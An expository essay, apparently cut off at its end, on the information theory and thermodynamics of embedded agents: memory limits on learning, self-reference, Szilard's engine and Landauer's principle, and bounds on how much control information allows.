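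An agent with enough memory can learn the string easily. Each observation gives it an equation, and slightly more than d equations usually determine a string of d bits. For a string of 1,000 bits, storing the equations takes about a million bits. An agent with little memory can wait for observations that select a single position, which directly reveal the bit there. It then needs little more than 1,000 bits of memory, but each such observation has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

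Ran Raz proved in 2016 that no method avoids this choice between more memory and more observations. Berg and colleagues report that an agent learning a d-bit string with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) observations. For a 1,000-bit string, an agent with less than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least about a trillion observations. Raz later extended the result to a large class of learning problems, and Garg and colleagues proved that random errors in the answers raise the memory requirement further.

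The agent needs so much memory because partial knowledge can take more memory to store than the answer. After 500 independent equations, the string could be any of 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates, and recording which candidates remain takes about 250,000 bits. Once the agent knows the string, it needs only 1,000 bits. An agent with ample memory for the final belief may therefore have too little for the intermediate beliefs that lead to it.

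### A world that contains the believer

Now suppose the agent is part of the world it is learning about. The world has ten parts with two states each, and four of these parts are the agent's memory. The world has 1,024 possible states and the memory has 16, so each memory state occurs in 64 states of the world. The agent therefore can't hold a lossless model, meaning one that distinguishes every possible state of the world.

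A world may have a short exact description, just as a repetitive million-digit string does. The rule of Conway's Game of Life fits in a few lines, and an agent living on the grid could store it along with a simple starting pattern. But the agent would have to run the rule forward from the start to find out what the rest of the grid looks like now, and the pattern could grow too large for the agent's memory.

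In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For example, the valve and the robot's one-bit memory cell together have four states. For the robot to know that the present state is (open, 1), a 1 in its memory must mean "the valve is open and my memory holds 1". For it to know that the state is (closed, 1), the 1 must instead mean "the valve is closed and my memory holds 1", and it can't mean both. The robot can still measure the valve perfectly by using 1 for open and 0 for closed, but then it can never correctly identify the state (closed, 1).

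Breuer's theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic. It doesn't apply to an outside observer with a separate memory, who could distinguish all four states. It also assumes that at least two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state. Some restricted worlds don't meet this condition. For example, if the only possible combinations for the thermostat described earlier are (On, 20°) and (Off, 21°), it is in a different state for each temperature.

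David Wolpert derived a related limit that doesn't depend on memory size in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). His *inference device* is anything that has a setup and gives a yes-or-no conclusion, such as a computer programmed to forecast rain. The device can infer a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. No device can infer its own conclusion, because it can't correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?"

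Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if each can be set up independently of the other. Someone could set the first device to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, so one of them will be wrong whatever they conclude. Wolpert took this as an argument that, even in a classical world without chaos, knowing enough about the present wouldn't let someone predict the future without error, as Laplace claimed it would. But his theorems only rule out a device that is guaranteed to be right about every question, and a device could still be right about nearly everything else.

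### Programs that contain their own code

It might seem that an agent can't model itself at all, because the model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on without end. Computer science has an answer to this. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete text. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. Here is a version in English:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

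Anyone who carries out the instruction reproduces the whole line. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 generalises this. Whatever a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own. An agent can therefore have a complete and exact copy of its own code, which takes up roughly as much memory as the code itself.

This answers the objection about an endless regress, but the other limits remain. A quine reproduces one text that its author fixed in advance, so it doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem, which is about distinguishing every state the system could be in. The agent's working memory, unlike its code, also changes with each observation, and an agent that tried to keep an exact copy of all its memory next to the original would soon run out of room. Nor can an agent learn anything about the rest of the world just from knowing its own code.

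An agent also cannot always use its code to predict what it will do. If its decision procedure begins by simulating itself, the simulated agent begins by simulating itself too, and the agent never reaches a decision. By the recursion theorem, some predictions are impossible. Given any program designed to forecast the yes-or-no outputs of other programs, we can write one that obtains its own code, runs the forecaster on it and outputs the opposite of the forecast.

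### A memory the environment can rewrite

An embedded agent's environment can change its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring studied what happens when the environment can replace the agent's entire memory at every step. They gave the agent unlimited computing power to find out whether even a perfect reasoner could trust its memory.

The agent has one way to test its memory, which is to work out what it would have done after each remembered observation and compare this with the recorded actions. A mismatch proves that the record is false, but a false record can also pass the test. For example, an environment could let the agent act normally for a while, then delete the second half of the latest stretch of memory and change the last observation that remains. The agent can't detect the loss because it would still have taken every recorded action.

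A reliable watch would reveal missing time, but it would not expose every false history. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can keep deceiving some agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions, because their behaviour becomes predictable enough for the environment to forge a record of it. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge is harder to predict, and that the environment could deceive it only a finite number of times. They acknowledge a gap in their argument for this last claim and do not present it as a theorem.

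They prove that an agent with an unreliable memory may need to act at random. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and the environment keeps resetting its memory to the same state. The agent gets a reward only when its action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets a reward half the time. The absent-minded driver benefits from randomness for the same reason.

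An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a harder problem. It doesn't know the time or what it has done before, so to interpret its present memory it must consider how it might have acted in the past. This reasoning is circular, because those actions depended on how it interpreted its memory then. Orseau and Ring avoid the circularity by averaging over every possible sequence of actions and giving more weight to environments that short programs can produce. They concede that there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

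### Two recent models of embedded agents

Two research groups published formal models of embedded agents in 2025, one concentrating on limited size and the other on self-reference. Lewandowski and colleagues, who model the agent as a finite patch of a larger computation, introduced a measure called *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour when given its past behaviour. Interactivity is therefore, up to small corrections, the algorithmic mutual information between the agent's past and its future. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future has a very short description, and an agent that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help describe its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity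 an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested neural networks on a task in which the agent observes only its own actions and must keep producing behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to. Networks whose layers compute only linear functions sustained this, at a higher level when they had more layers, but standard nonlinear networks didn't. The researchers conclude that an agent in a bigger world does worse if it ever stops learning. But they prove this only for agents that seek interactivity, and their practical measure of interactivity is the benefit of continued learning, which is zero by definition for an agent that has stopped.

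Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on AIXI, but their agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself. Each agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. When several such agents meet, each has to predict others that are predicting it, which makes it hard to include the true universe among the possibilities they consider. Meulemans and colleagues do this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random.

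The oracle makes these agents' predictions about one another consistent, but no ordinary computer can compute its answers, so the model doesn't show how agents with finite memory could make consistent predictions. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple universes will treat its own policy and its environment as sharing information from the start, because a universe has a shorter description if its agents are alike. This mutual information is part of the agent's initial probabilities, while any correlation between its memory and the outside world depends on how the two physically interact.

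## The one-molecule engine: how learning correlates a memory with a system

The simplest physical system that shows a memory becoming correlated with the outside world is a box containing a single gas molecule. The physicist Leo Szilard described it in 1929 while working on the older question of whether an observer who knows enough could break the second law of thermodynamics.

James Clerk Maxwell posed the puzzle in an 1867 letter, quoted in Kastner's *Maxwell's Demon* (2026). Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole in it. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. It lets slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A, so A gets hotter and B gets colder, although the being has done no work. As Bennett (1987) pointed out, such a being could keep a steam engine's boiler hot and its condenser cold forever without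 fuel. Maxwell wrote that people can't do what the being does, "not being clever enough". He wanted to show that the second law of thermodynamics is only statistical.

Physicists came to call the being Maxwell's demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* recounts Marian Smoluchowski's explanation of why a simple mechanism can't do the demon's job. Suppose a trapdoor on a weak spring opens only when a fast molecule hits it from one side. Collisions soon warm the trapdoor to the temperature of the gas, and it then flaps at random and lets molecules through both ways. But Smoluchowski allowed that a device might work if intelligent beings operated it, and Szilard set out to examine that exception.

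### The cycle

In Szilard's engine, a molecule moves around a box and constantly exchanges energy with the walls, which are at temperature T. A demon operates the engine using a one-bit memory, which starts blank at 0. Bennett (1982) describes the cycle in *Thermodynamics of Computation*.

The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on the left or the right. It then records which side the molecule is on, leaving the memory at 0 for left and changing it to 1 for right. Next, it puts a piston on the empty side and removes the partition. The molecule pushes the piston back until it can move through the whole box again, and the moving piston lifts a weight. Finally, the demon resets the memory to 0.

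A one-molecule gas in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the molecule expands slowly from half the box to the full volume V, it does this much work:

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

*A Friendly Guide to Exorcising Maxwell's Demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) puts this at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Lifting a one-gram weight by a centimetre would take about 34 million billion cycles. The energy comes from the walls as heat. One bit of entropy is k ln 2 in physical units, so drawing kT ln 2 of heat from surroundings at temperature T lowers their entropy by exactly 1 bit.

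The table gives the entropies in bits for someone who looks at neither the molecule nor the memory.

| Stage | Side of the molecule | Memory | Joint entropy | Mutual information | Surroundings, change since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition inserted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Side recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Work extracted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Memory reset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

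The molecule is equally likely to be in either half throughout, so the entropy of which side it is on is always 1 bit. Inserting the partition doesn't change this, but it keeps the molecule on one side long enough for a record of its position to stay true.

Recording leaves (left, 0) unchanged and turns (right, 0) into (right, 1). The two possible states remain distinct, so the step is reversible and the joint entropy stays at 1 bit. The memory's own entropy rises from zero to 1 bit, because it could now hold either value. The mutual information therefore rises from 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and the demon has used up a blank memory cell.

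Once the molecule can move through the whole box again, the record shows only where it used to be. The mutual information is back to zero, the joint entropy has risen to 2 bits, and the surroundings have lost 1 bit of entropy. If the cycle ended here, the engine would have turned heat entirely into work, and the only other change would be a random bit in a previously blank memory cell.

Resetting the memory has to turn both 0 and 1 into 0. Reversible laws don't allow two states of the world to become one, so the memory's bit of entropy must go somewhere else. If it goes into the walls as heat, the demon has to do at least kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the engine extracted.

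The demon doesn't need a mind. Karl Popper devised a version with a weight on each side of the partition, hung so that the molecule lifts one of them whichever way it pushes, and nobody has to measure where the molecule is. The partition ends up at the left or right end of the box, and its position records where the molecule was. To run the engine again, someone has to return the partition to the middle from an unknown end, which is the same two-to-one operation as resetting the memory. Because of this step, the engine doesn't break the second law, although Paul Feyerabend, who first published the idea, claimed that it does.

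### Where the cost falls

Szilard assumed the second law holds and looked for the step that keeps it from being violated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ruled out the other steps and settled on measurement. But Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003) points out that the detailed calculation at the end of Szilard's paper places the entropy increase in the reset.

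Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor defended the measurement view with a physical model. Their demon shines light into one half of the box and looks for scattering. The box already glows with thermal radiation, so the demon needs a photon with much more energy than kT to see anything against the glow. That photon takes more energy than the engine delivers, but other ways of finding the molecule might take less.

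In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that some logical operations necessarily produce heat. He called an operation logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its input. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have received any of three pairs of inputs. *Landauer's principle*, in its usual form, is that resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 turns at least kT ln 2 of work into heat. Later authors restated it for single strings, without probabilities.

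A box with one molecule can also serve as the memory, with left for 0 and right for 1. To reset it, the demon removes the partition, inserts a piston at the far right and slowly pushes it to the middle. This is the engine's expansion in reverse, and it takes kT ln 2 of work. If the demon only wants to destroy the old bit, it can remove the partition, wait and put it back. That takes no work, but leaves a new random bit instead of a blank cell.

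Bennett then showed how to measure the molecule's position without having to produce a minimum amount of heat. The demon's memory is a tiny magnet that starts out pointing in a known direction. The demon slowly applies a sideways magnetic field until the magnet has no bias toward up or down and responds to very small disturbances. The molecule slightly distorts the field, which tips the magnet upwards if the molecule is on the right. The demon then slowly removes the sideways field, and the magnet settles into a direction that records which side the molecule is on. The process produces less heat when it runs more slowly.

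The demon could run the measurement backwards and restore the magnet without doing any net work, but only while the molecule is still on the recorded side. Extracting work destroys this correlation between the molecule and the memory. The demon then has nothing to compare the memory with, so it has to reset an unknown bit.

Oliver Penrose had reached the same conclusion in 1970. He argued that a demon with a finite memory eventually fills it with old results, and must then either stop or reset some of it, which increases entropy elsewhere. Landauer remarked in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that all the first answers in this field had been misleading.

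Some researchers still reject this answer. Kastner argues that measurement stops the demon from violating the second law, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how well anyone can locate a molecule without disturbing it. *Disentangling Brillouin's Negentropy Law of Information and Landauer's Law on Data Erasure* (2026) defends Brillouin and argues that Landauer confused information with the physical data that carry it. Most work on the thermodynamics of computation follows Bennett, as does the table above.

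### Blank memory as fuel

In Bennett's analysis, blank memory is a kind of fuel, and Szilard's engine uses up one blank cell per cycle. A tape of N zeros can do NkT ln 2 of work as it becomes random, much as compressed gas does work as it expands.

Seth Lloyd worked out how far this fuel goes in *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy* (1989). He proved that a demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings, without a compensating increase elsewhere, by

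maximum entropy of its recording device − initial entropy of the device

Suppose a demon has a 100-bit memory that already holds 60 random bits. The memory can hold at most 100 bits of entropy, so the demon can remove 40 bits of entropy from its surroundings. It could do this by running Szilard's engine 40 times, once for each blank cell, which would yield about 10⁻¹⁹ joules of work at room temperature. The memory's entropy would rise from 60 bits to 100, and nothing outside the demon would have to gain entropy.

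For the 41st cycle, the demon has to record over an old random bit. The old bit and the molecule's side together have 2 bits of entropy before the recording and 1 bit after it, so the demon must transfer 1 bit of entropy to the surroundings during the measurement. Bennett still attributes this transfer to the overwriting, because attributing it to measurement would suggest that copying onto blank tape must also transfer entropy to the surroundings.

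The limit depends on the memory's entropy, not on how many cells are in use. Bennett gives the example of seven identical copies of a random tape. The demon can subtract one copy from each of the others, digit by digit, which leaves one random tape and six blank ones. Likewise, if 20 of the 60 bits in Lloyd's formula were copies of other bits in the memory, the initial entropy would be 40 bits. The demon could clear the 20 duplicates without producing entropy and remove 60 bits of entropy from its surroundings.

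Lloyd concluded that a demon with human-scale recording devices could lower the entropy of a gas only negligibly. A litre of helium at room temperature and pressure has about 5 × 10²³ bits of entropy, and a blank terabyte of memory could remove about one part in 66 billion of it. Lloyd's proof leaves open whether a system that is already highly correlated with its environment could do much more. He suggested that this might happen in a universe that expands and then contracts to a state of low entropy, where correlations formed during the expansion would let particles act as demons for one another.

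### Does learning take work?

Yudkowsky applied this physics to belief in a 2008 essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. He argues that knowledge is physical because it has to be represented in a brain, and that an accurate representation of a system has to correlate with that system. In his example, a glass of water is equally likely to be in any of four states, and a demon's memory matches the state exactly. As with the valve and the matching memory cell described earlier, the demon can use up the 2 bits of mutual information to put the water into a single known state without raising entropy anywhere. On this view, hot water is thermodynamically cold to someone who knows the position and velocity of every molecule in it.

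Yudkowsky concludes that a system can't gain mutual information with another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. Otherwise, he argues, someone could build a working Maxwell's demon.

The claim that correlation requires interaction holds up well. If a memory and a valve start out independent, and each then changes without influence from the other or from a common source, every joint probability remains the product of two separate probabilities, so the mutual information stays at zero. The interaction can be indirect, though. An astronomer's memory becomes correlated with a distant star through light that left the star long ago, and a person can learn about a valve from someone else's notes.

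The claim about work is harder to defend. In the table, recording the side raises the mutual information by 1 bit but leaves the joint entropy and the surroundings unchanged. According to Bennett's analysis, this step requires no minimum amount of work if the memory is blank. Yudkowsky's argument from the second law shows only that the demon must do work at some point in a complete cycle, and the work of resetting the memory is enough to meet that requirement.

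Yudkowsky mentions the view that erasure is what takes work, but calls the distinction "a matter of words and perspective". This is fair for an agent that keeps reusing its memory, since a full cycle takes the same total work on either description. But an agent with a supply of blank memory can keep learning with no minimum amount of work until the supply runs out. If someone else provided the blank memory, the agent may never have to do the work of erasure itself. To know how much more it can learn with little work, an agent should therefore check how much blank memory it has left.

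### Does Landauer's principle assume the second law?

John Earman and John Norton, two philosophers of physics, questioned in 1998 whether information explains anything about the demon. *Too Good to Be True* (Norton 2026) restates their argument. If we assume that the demon obeys the second law, it must produce enough entropy somewhere to offset any reduction it causes, and we learn nothing fundamental by attributing that entropy to information processing. If we don't assume this, we need independent evidence that processing information produces entropy, and Earman and Norton say that nobody has supplied any.

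Bennett largely accepted this in his 2003 reply. He agreed that Landauer's principle is in a sense a consequence or restatement of the second law, but argued that it still has explanatory value. It corrects the belief, which he attributes to von Neumann, Gabor and Brillouin, that every measurement, copy or logical operation unavoidably dissipates about kT of energy. Jeffrey Bub had given similar arguments in *Maxwell's demon and the thermodynamics of computation* (2002).

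Bennett argued that a demon Earman and Norton had designed to avoid erasure still has to export entropy. Its memory starts at L. If the molecule is on the right, the memory changes to R, and the demon runs a routine that extracts the work and then switches the memory back to L. If the molecule is on the left, the demon runs a different routine, and the memory stays at L. Neither routine resets an unknown bit, but in Bennett's account both lead back to the same first instruction. Just before that point, the demon's place in its program still shows which side the molecule was on. When the two paths merge, two states become one, and the demon has to export a bit of entropy as it would in an ordinary reset.

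Others reply that the principle has independent support. Jordan and Manikandan (2019) say that it follows easily from basic thermodynamics and statistical physics, and that experiments agree with it. They also say that if erasure dissipated no heat, Szilard's engine could violate the second law, but this is the kind of argument that Earman and Norton call circular. *Going Round in Circles* (2014), by James Ladyman and Katie Robertson, reviews a longer exchange. Norton argued in 2005 that nobody had proved the principle, Ladyman and colleagues offered a new proof, Norton called it unsound, and Ladyman and Robertson defended the proof.

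The circularity matters less for how memories become correlated with the world. The table's entries follow from reversibility, a feature of the laws of mechanics that doesn't presuppose the second law. Norton uses the same feature to rule out every kind of demon. By Liouville's theorem, the volume of possible exact states stays constant as a closed system changes, so no device inside the system can reduce it, with or without a memory.

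Norton also denies that a memory's uncertainty is thermodynamic entropy. A molecule in an open box moves between the two halves, while a molecule that stores a bit must stay in one half, and the probabilities describe only our ignorance of which half it is in. If a memory has a 90 per cent probability of holding 0, its Shannon entropy is 0.47 bits, but Norton says that every reset procedure in the literature still creates a full bit of thermodynamic entropy, because each one begins by letting the memory move freely between its states.

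A reset designed for the 90 per cent figure could apparently use less work. The demon first slides the partition until the left side makes up 90 per cent of the box. This usually yields a little work and occasionally requires a larger amount, with an average gain of 0.53 kT ln 2. The demon then removes the partition and compresses the molecule into the left half, which takes kT ln 2 of work, so the whole reset requires a net 0.47 kT ln 2 on average. This assumes that the demon can move the partition slowly without wasting any energy, which Norton rejects as well.

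### The cost of thermal fluctuations

Norton's more recent objection applies to every step of the cycle. A molecular-scale machine is always shaking with thermal energy, and the shaking can undo whatever the machine has just done. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, gives figures for the one-molecule engine. The molecule is supposed to take in 0.69 kT of heat as it expands, but its energy is constantly fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.2 kT. To make a step reliable, the demon has to create entropy:

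ΔS = k ln (W_fin / W_init)

W_fin is the probability that the step finishes, and W_init is the probability that a fluctuation carries it back to the start. Achieving odds of 20 to 1 requires producing about 3k of entropy, or 4.3 bits. A single step at those odds therefore produces over four times as much entropy as the engine removes in a whole cycle, and each cycle has several steps.

This threatens Bennett's claim that recording need not generate any minimum amount of heat. Bennett knew that fluctuations could corrupt his magnetic memory, but saw no fundamental obstacle to making both the error rate and the heat as small as anyone likes. Norton says the demon can reduce one only by increasing the other. He argues that a later mechanical version of Bennett's measuring device, which relies on a rocking keel, would rock too wildly to measure anything.

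Wayne Myrvold responded in *Shakin' All Over* (2020) with a proof of Landauer's principle that takes fluctuations into account, and published *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound* in 2024. In a joint note, Myrvold and Norton agreed that their analyses are compatible, though Myrvold did not commit himself to Norton's conclusion. Landauer's principle sets a minimum dissipation for resetting a memory, so it would not be contradicted if reliability required more.

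If Norton is right, Yudkowsky's claim that learning takes work is true of any molecular-scale memory, even a blank one. But the work would be needed to make the recording reliable, and by Norton's formula the amount depends on the number of steps and the odds of finishing them, not on how many bits the memory gains.

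## How much control a bit of information gives

A robot whose memory matches a valve's state can close the valve without raising entropy anywhere, because it uses up an existing correlation. Touchette and Lloyd derived a general limit from this idea in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). Each bit of information an agent has about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without looking.

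The comparison with not looking matters because some actions lower entropy without any information. Earplugs block noise the same way whatever the noise is, while noise-cancelling headphones pick up the sound and play its inverse. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is *blind*, like the earplugs, if its actions are statistically independent of the state they act on, and *sighted*, like the headphones, if they are not. Control engineers call blind policies open-loop control and sighted policies closed-loop control.

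### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of a system before the agent acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The baseline B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution.

Suppose our robot can either leave the valve alone or turn it to the other position. Neither action sends both starting positions to the same final position, so a blind policy can't lower the valve's entropy, and B is zero. With a sensor that errs one time in ten, the robot has 0.53 bits of information about the valve. If it turns the valve whenever its memory holds "open", the valve ends up closed 90 per cent of the time. The valve's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits, which is the most the theorem allows.

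If the robot had a spring-loaded lever that closed the valve from either position, B would be 1 bit and the robot wouldn't need a sensor. The bit of entropy removed from the valve would have to go into the lever's surroundings, but the theorem covers only the valve's entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof in 2004. Write H(X|A) for the average entropy of X that remains once we know the action, so that I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A). Now consider only the occasions on which the agent takes some particular action a. A blind policy that always took a would do equally well from the same mix of starting states, so it can't remove more than B bits on those occasions. This gives the first line of the proof:

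H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B, for each action a

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B, averaging over the actions

H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), because knowing the action can't raise the entropy on average

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

This proof uses only probability theory. The one from 2000 starts from physics, with a system and the rest of the world, R, that together conserve entropy. If R′ is the state of the rest of the world afterwards, conservation means that

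H(X) − H(Y) = [H(R′) − H(R)] + [I(X;R) − I(Y;R′)]

The first bracket is entropy moved elsewhere and the second is correlation used up, as in Daniel C's classification.

The robot often removes less than one bit of entropy per bit of information. Suppose the valve starts open 80 per cent of the time, giving it 0.72 bits of entropy. With the same sensor and rule, the robot has 0.36 bits of information but removes only 0.25 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra reduction divided by the information, which is about 71 per cent here. The third line of the proof accounts for the loss. If the valve ends up open, there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot left it alone, so the final state is still correlated with the action.

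### A guessing game

A guessing game shows how the limit works with more than two states. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player can do no better than enter the same string every time, say 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings with probability 1/32. The output's entropy is 2/32 × 4 + 30/32 × 5 = 4.94 bits, about 0.06 bits below the 5 bits at the start.

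If the player can see some of the digits before guessing, they copy those digits and enter 1 for the rest.

| Digits seen | Output entropy | Reduction | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The fifth digit alone reduces the output entropy by 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not the contribution of each new bit. The first four digits gave the player a much smaller reduction than the theorem allowed, so the total is still within the limit after the fifth.

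Information is necessary for the extra reduction but not sufficient. A player could see all five digits and enter the opposite of each one. The guess would share 5 bits of information with the computer's string but never match it. The output entropy would stay at 5 bits, and the player would do worse than the blind one.

We can also use the theorem in reverse to test whether an agent is using information. Suppose we see only the game's inputs and outputs, and the output entropy is 2.83 bits. The reduction of 2.17 bits exceeds the blind limit by 1.17 bits, so the player must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The player who sees four digits has 4 bits, and we could get a bound closer to that by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits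 of information.

### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The baseline in the game is 1 bit, the most a blind player can remove from any starting distribution. A fixed guess merges only two strings into one output, and merging two possibilities loses at most 1 bit. A blind player can remove the full bit if the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because always entering 11111 then always gives 00000. If the strings are random, a blind player can remove only 0.06 bits. Touchette and Lloyd prove that a blind agent gains nothing by choosing its actions at random.

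The inequality would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy from the same start, although that comparison would be simpler. Suppose a wrong guess instead makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random, and the computer's string is equally likely to be 10101 or 01010. A player who sees the string has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player is wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.48 bits, a reduction of −2.48 bits. Adding 1 bit of information to that baseline gives a supposed limit of −1.48 bits, well below the 1 bit that the sighted player removes.

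The correct baseline for this version is zero. A blind player can achieve it if the computer's string is certain from the start, because always entering that string makes the output certain too. The proof needs these other starting distributions because the strings that remain possible once we know the guess can be very different from the original mix, and here each guess leaves only one possible string.

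The same baseline would be useless in a theorem about how much information can raise the average score of outcomes. Any policy's average gain is a weighted average of the gains from each combination of starting state and action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best combination. A blind policy that starts in that state and always takes that action achieves that gain, so no sighted policy could beat the baseline, however much information it had. Entropy reduction is different because it depends on the whole distribution, and a system that starts in a known state has no entropy to remove.

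### Holding a system steady

In many control problems the baseline is negative because the system becomes more disordered whatever the agent does. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a standard model of chaos in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes rx(1 − x) at each step. The controller can change r slightly to keep x near a target. When r is close to 3.78, each step widens the gap between two nearby values by about half on average, which adds about 0.59 bits of uncertainty about x.

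The controller must therefore gain at least 0.59 bits of information per step to stop the entropy rising. To keep x within an interval of a given width, it has to measure x to within about two-thirds of that width. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets. A controller with a sensor that rounded x to a grid came close to the limit. A controller with a sensor that added Gaussian noise instead was clearly less efficient. The comparison is approximate because it treats the rate of spreading as constant.

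Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved a version for systems that change continuously. Their result applies to a controller that keeps a system's probability distribution constant. If the controller stopped, the system's entropy would start to rise at some rate. While the controller is working, information must flow from the system to the controller's actions at least that fast, counting only information that the controller's earlier actions don't already contain.

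Suppose a faulty valve switches position by itself, on average once a minute from either position. To keep it closed a fraction ρ of the time, a robot needs at least this many bits per minute:

(2ρ − 1) log₂ (ρ / (1 − ρ))

Keeping the valve closed 90 per cent of the time requires 2.5 bits per minute, and keeping it closed 99 per cent of the time requires 6.5. The requirement grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

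The robot that uses the least information sometimes opens a closed valve on purpose. For the 90 per cent target, it should do so about once for every nine minutes the valve is closed, and close an open valve at a rate of about nine times per minute the valve is open. These actions reproduce the valve's own random behaviour in reverse. A robot that never opened a closed valve would need more information to reach the same target.

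When the aim is to spread a system out more than it would spread by itself, the limit can be negative. Leighton and colleagues give a case where the best controller needs no information, much as a card dealer can shuffle a pack without looking at the cards.

### Can one bit unlock more than one bit?

John Wentworth asked a similar question about optimisation. He conjectured that an agent that observes some extra bits of its environment can perform at most that many extra bits of optimisation, but then found a counterexample.

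Wentworth measures optimisation by how many different outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal and acts to bring it about. The amount of optimisation is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, for the best possible way of choosing actions. Engineers use the same quantity, called *channel capacity*, to measure how much a sender can communicate through a noisy line.

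Suppose the outcome is 0 if the agent's action matches a random bit and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't see the bit has no influence over the outcome, because both results are equally likely whatever it does, but an agent that sees the bit can choose either outcome. One bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation, as Wentworth had conjectured.

The counterexample is a lock with a random 50-bit password. The agent enters a guess along with a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is correct and a string of zeros otherwise. An agent that knows the password can choose any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, which is a million bits of optimisation. An agent that doesn't know it guesses correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50-bit password therefore adds a million bits of optimisation, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

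Each password digit the agent learns doubles its chance of getting through, and so roughly doubles its capacity. With 49 digits the agent has about half a million bits, and the last digit adds the other half million. Wentworth suggested that this doubling might be the fastest possible growth, but left the question open. Doubling can't describe every case, because in the simple case one observed bit raised the capacity from zero.

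This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because capacity and entropy reduction measure different things. In Wentworth's lock, an agent without the password almost always gets a string of zeros, so the outcome has hardly any entropy even though the agent has no choice about it.

The lock becomes a problem about entropy if it guards a register of a million random bits. A correct guess replaces the contents with the agent's message, and a wrong one leaves them unchanged. An agent that knows the password can fill the register with zeros and remove a million bits of entropy. But the baseline is also a million bits, because it is the most a blind policy can remove from any starting distribution. In some of those distributions the password is certain and only the register is random, so a blind policy that always enters that password clears the register. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore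 allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits, which is a correct bound but doesn't show what the agent gained from knowing the password.

### The lock has to exist already

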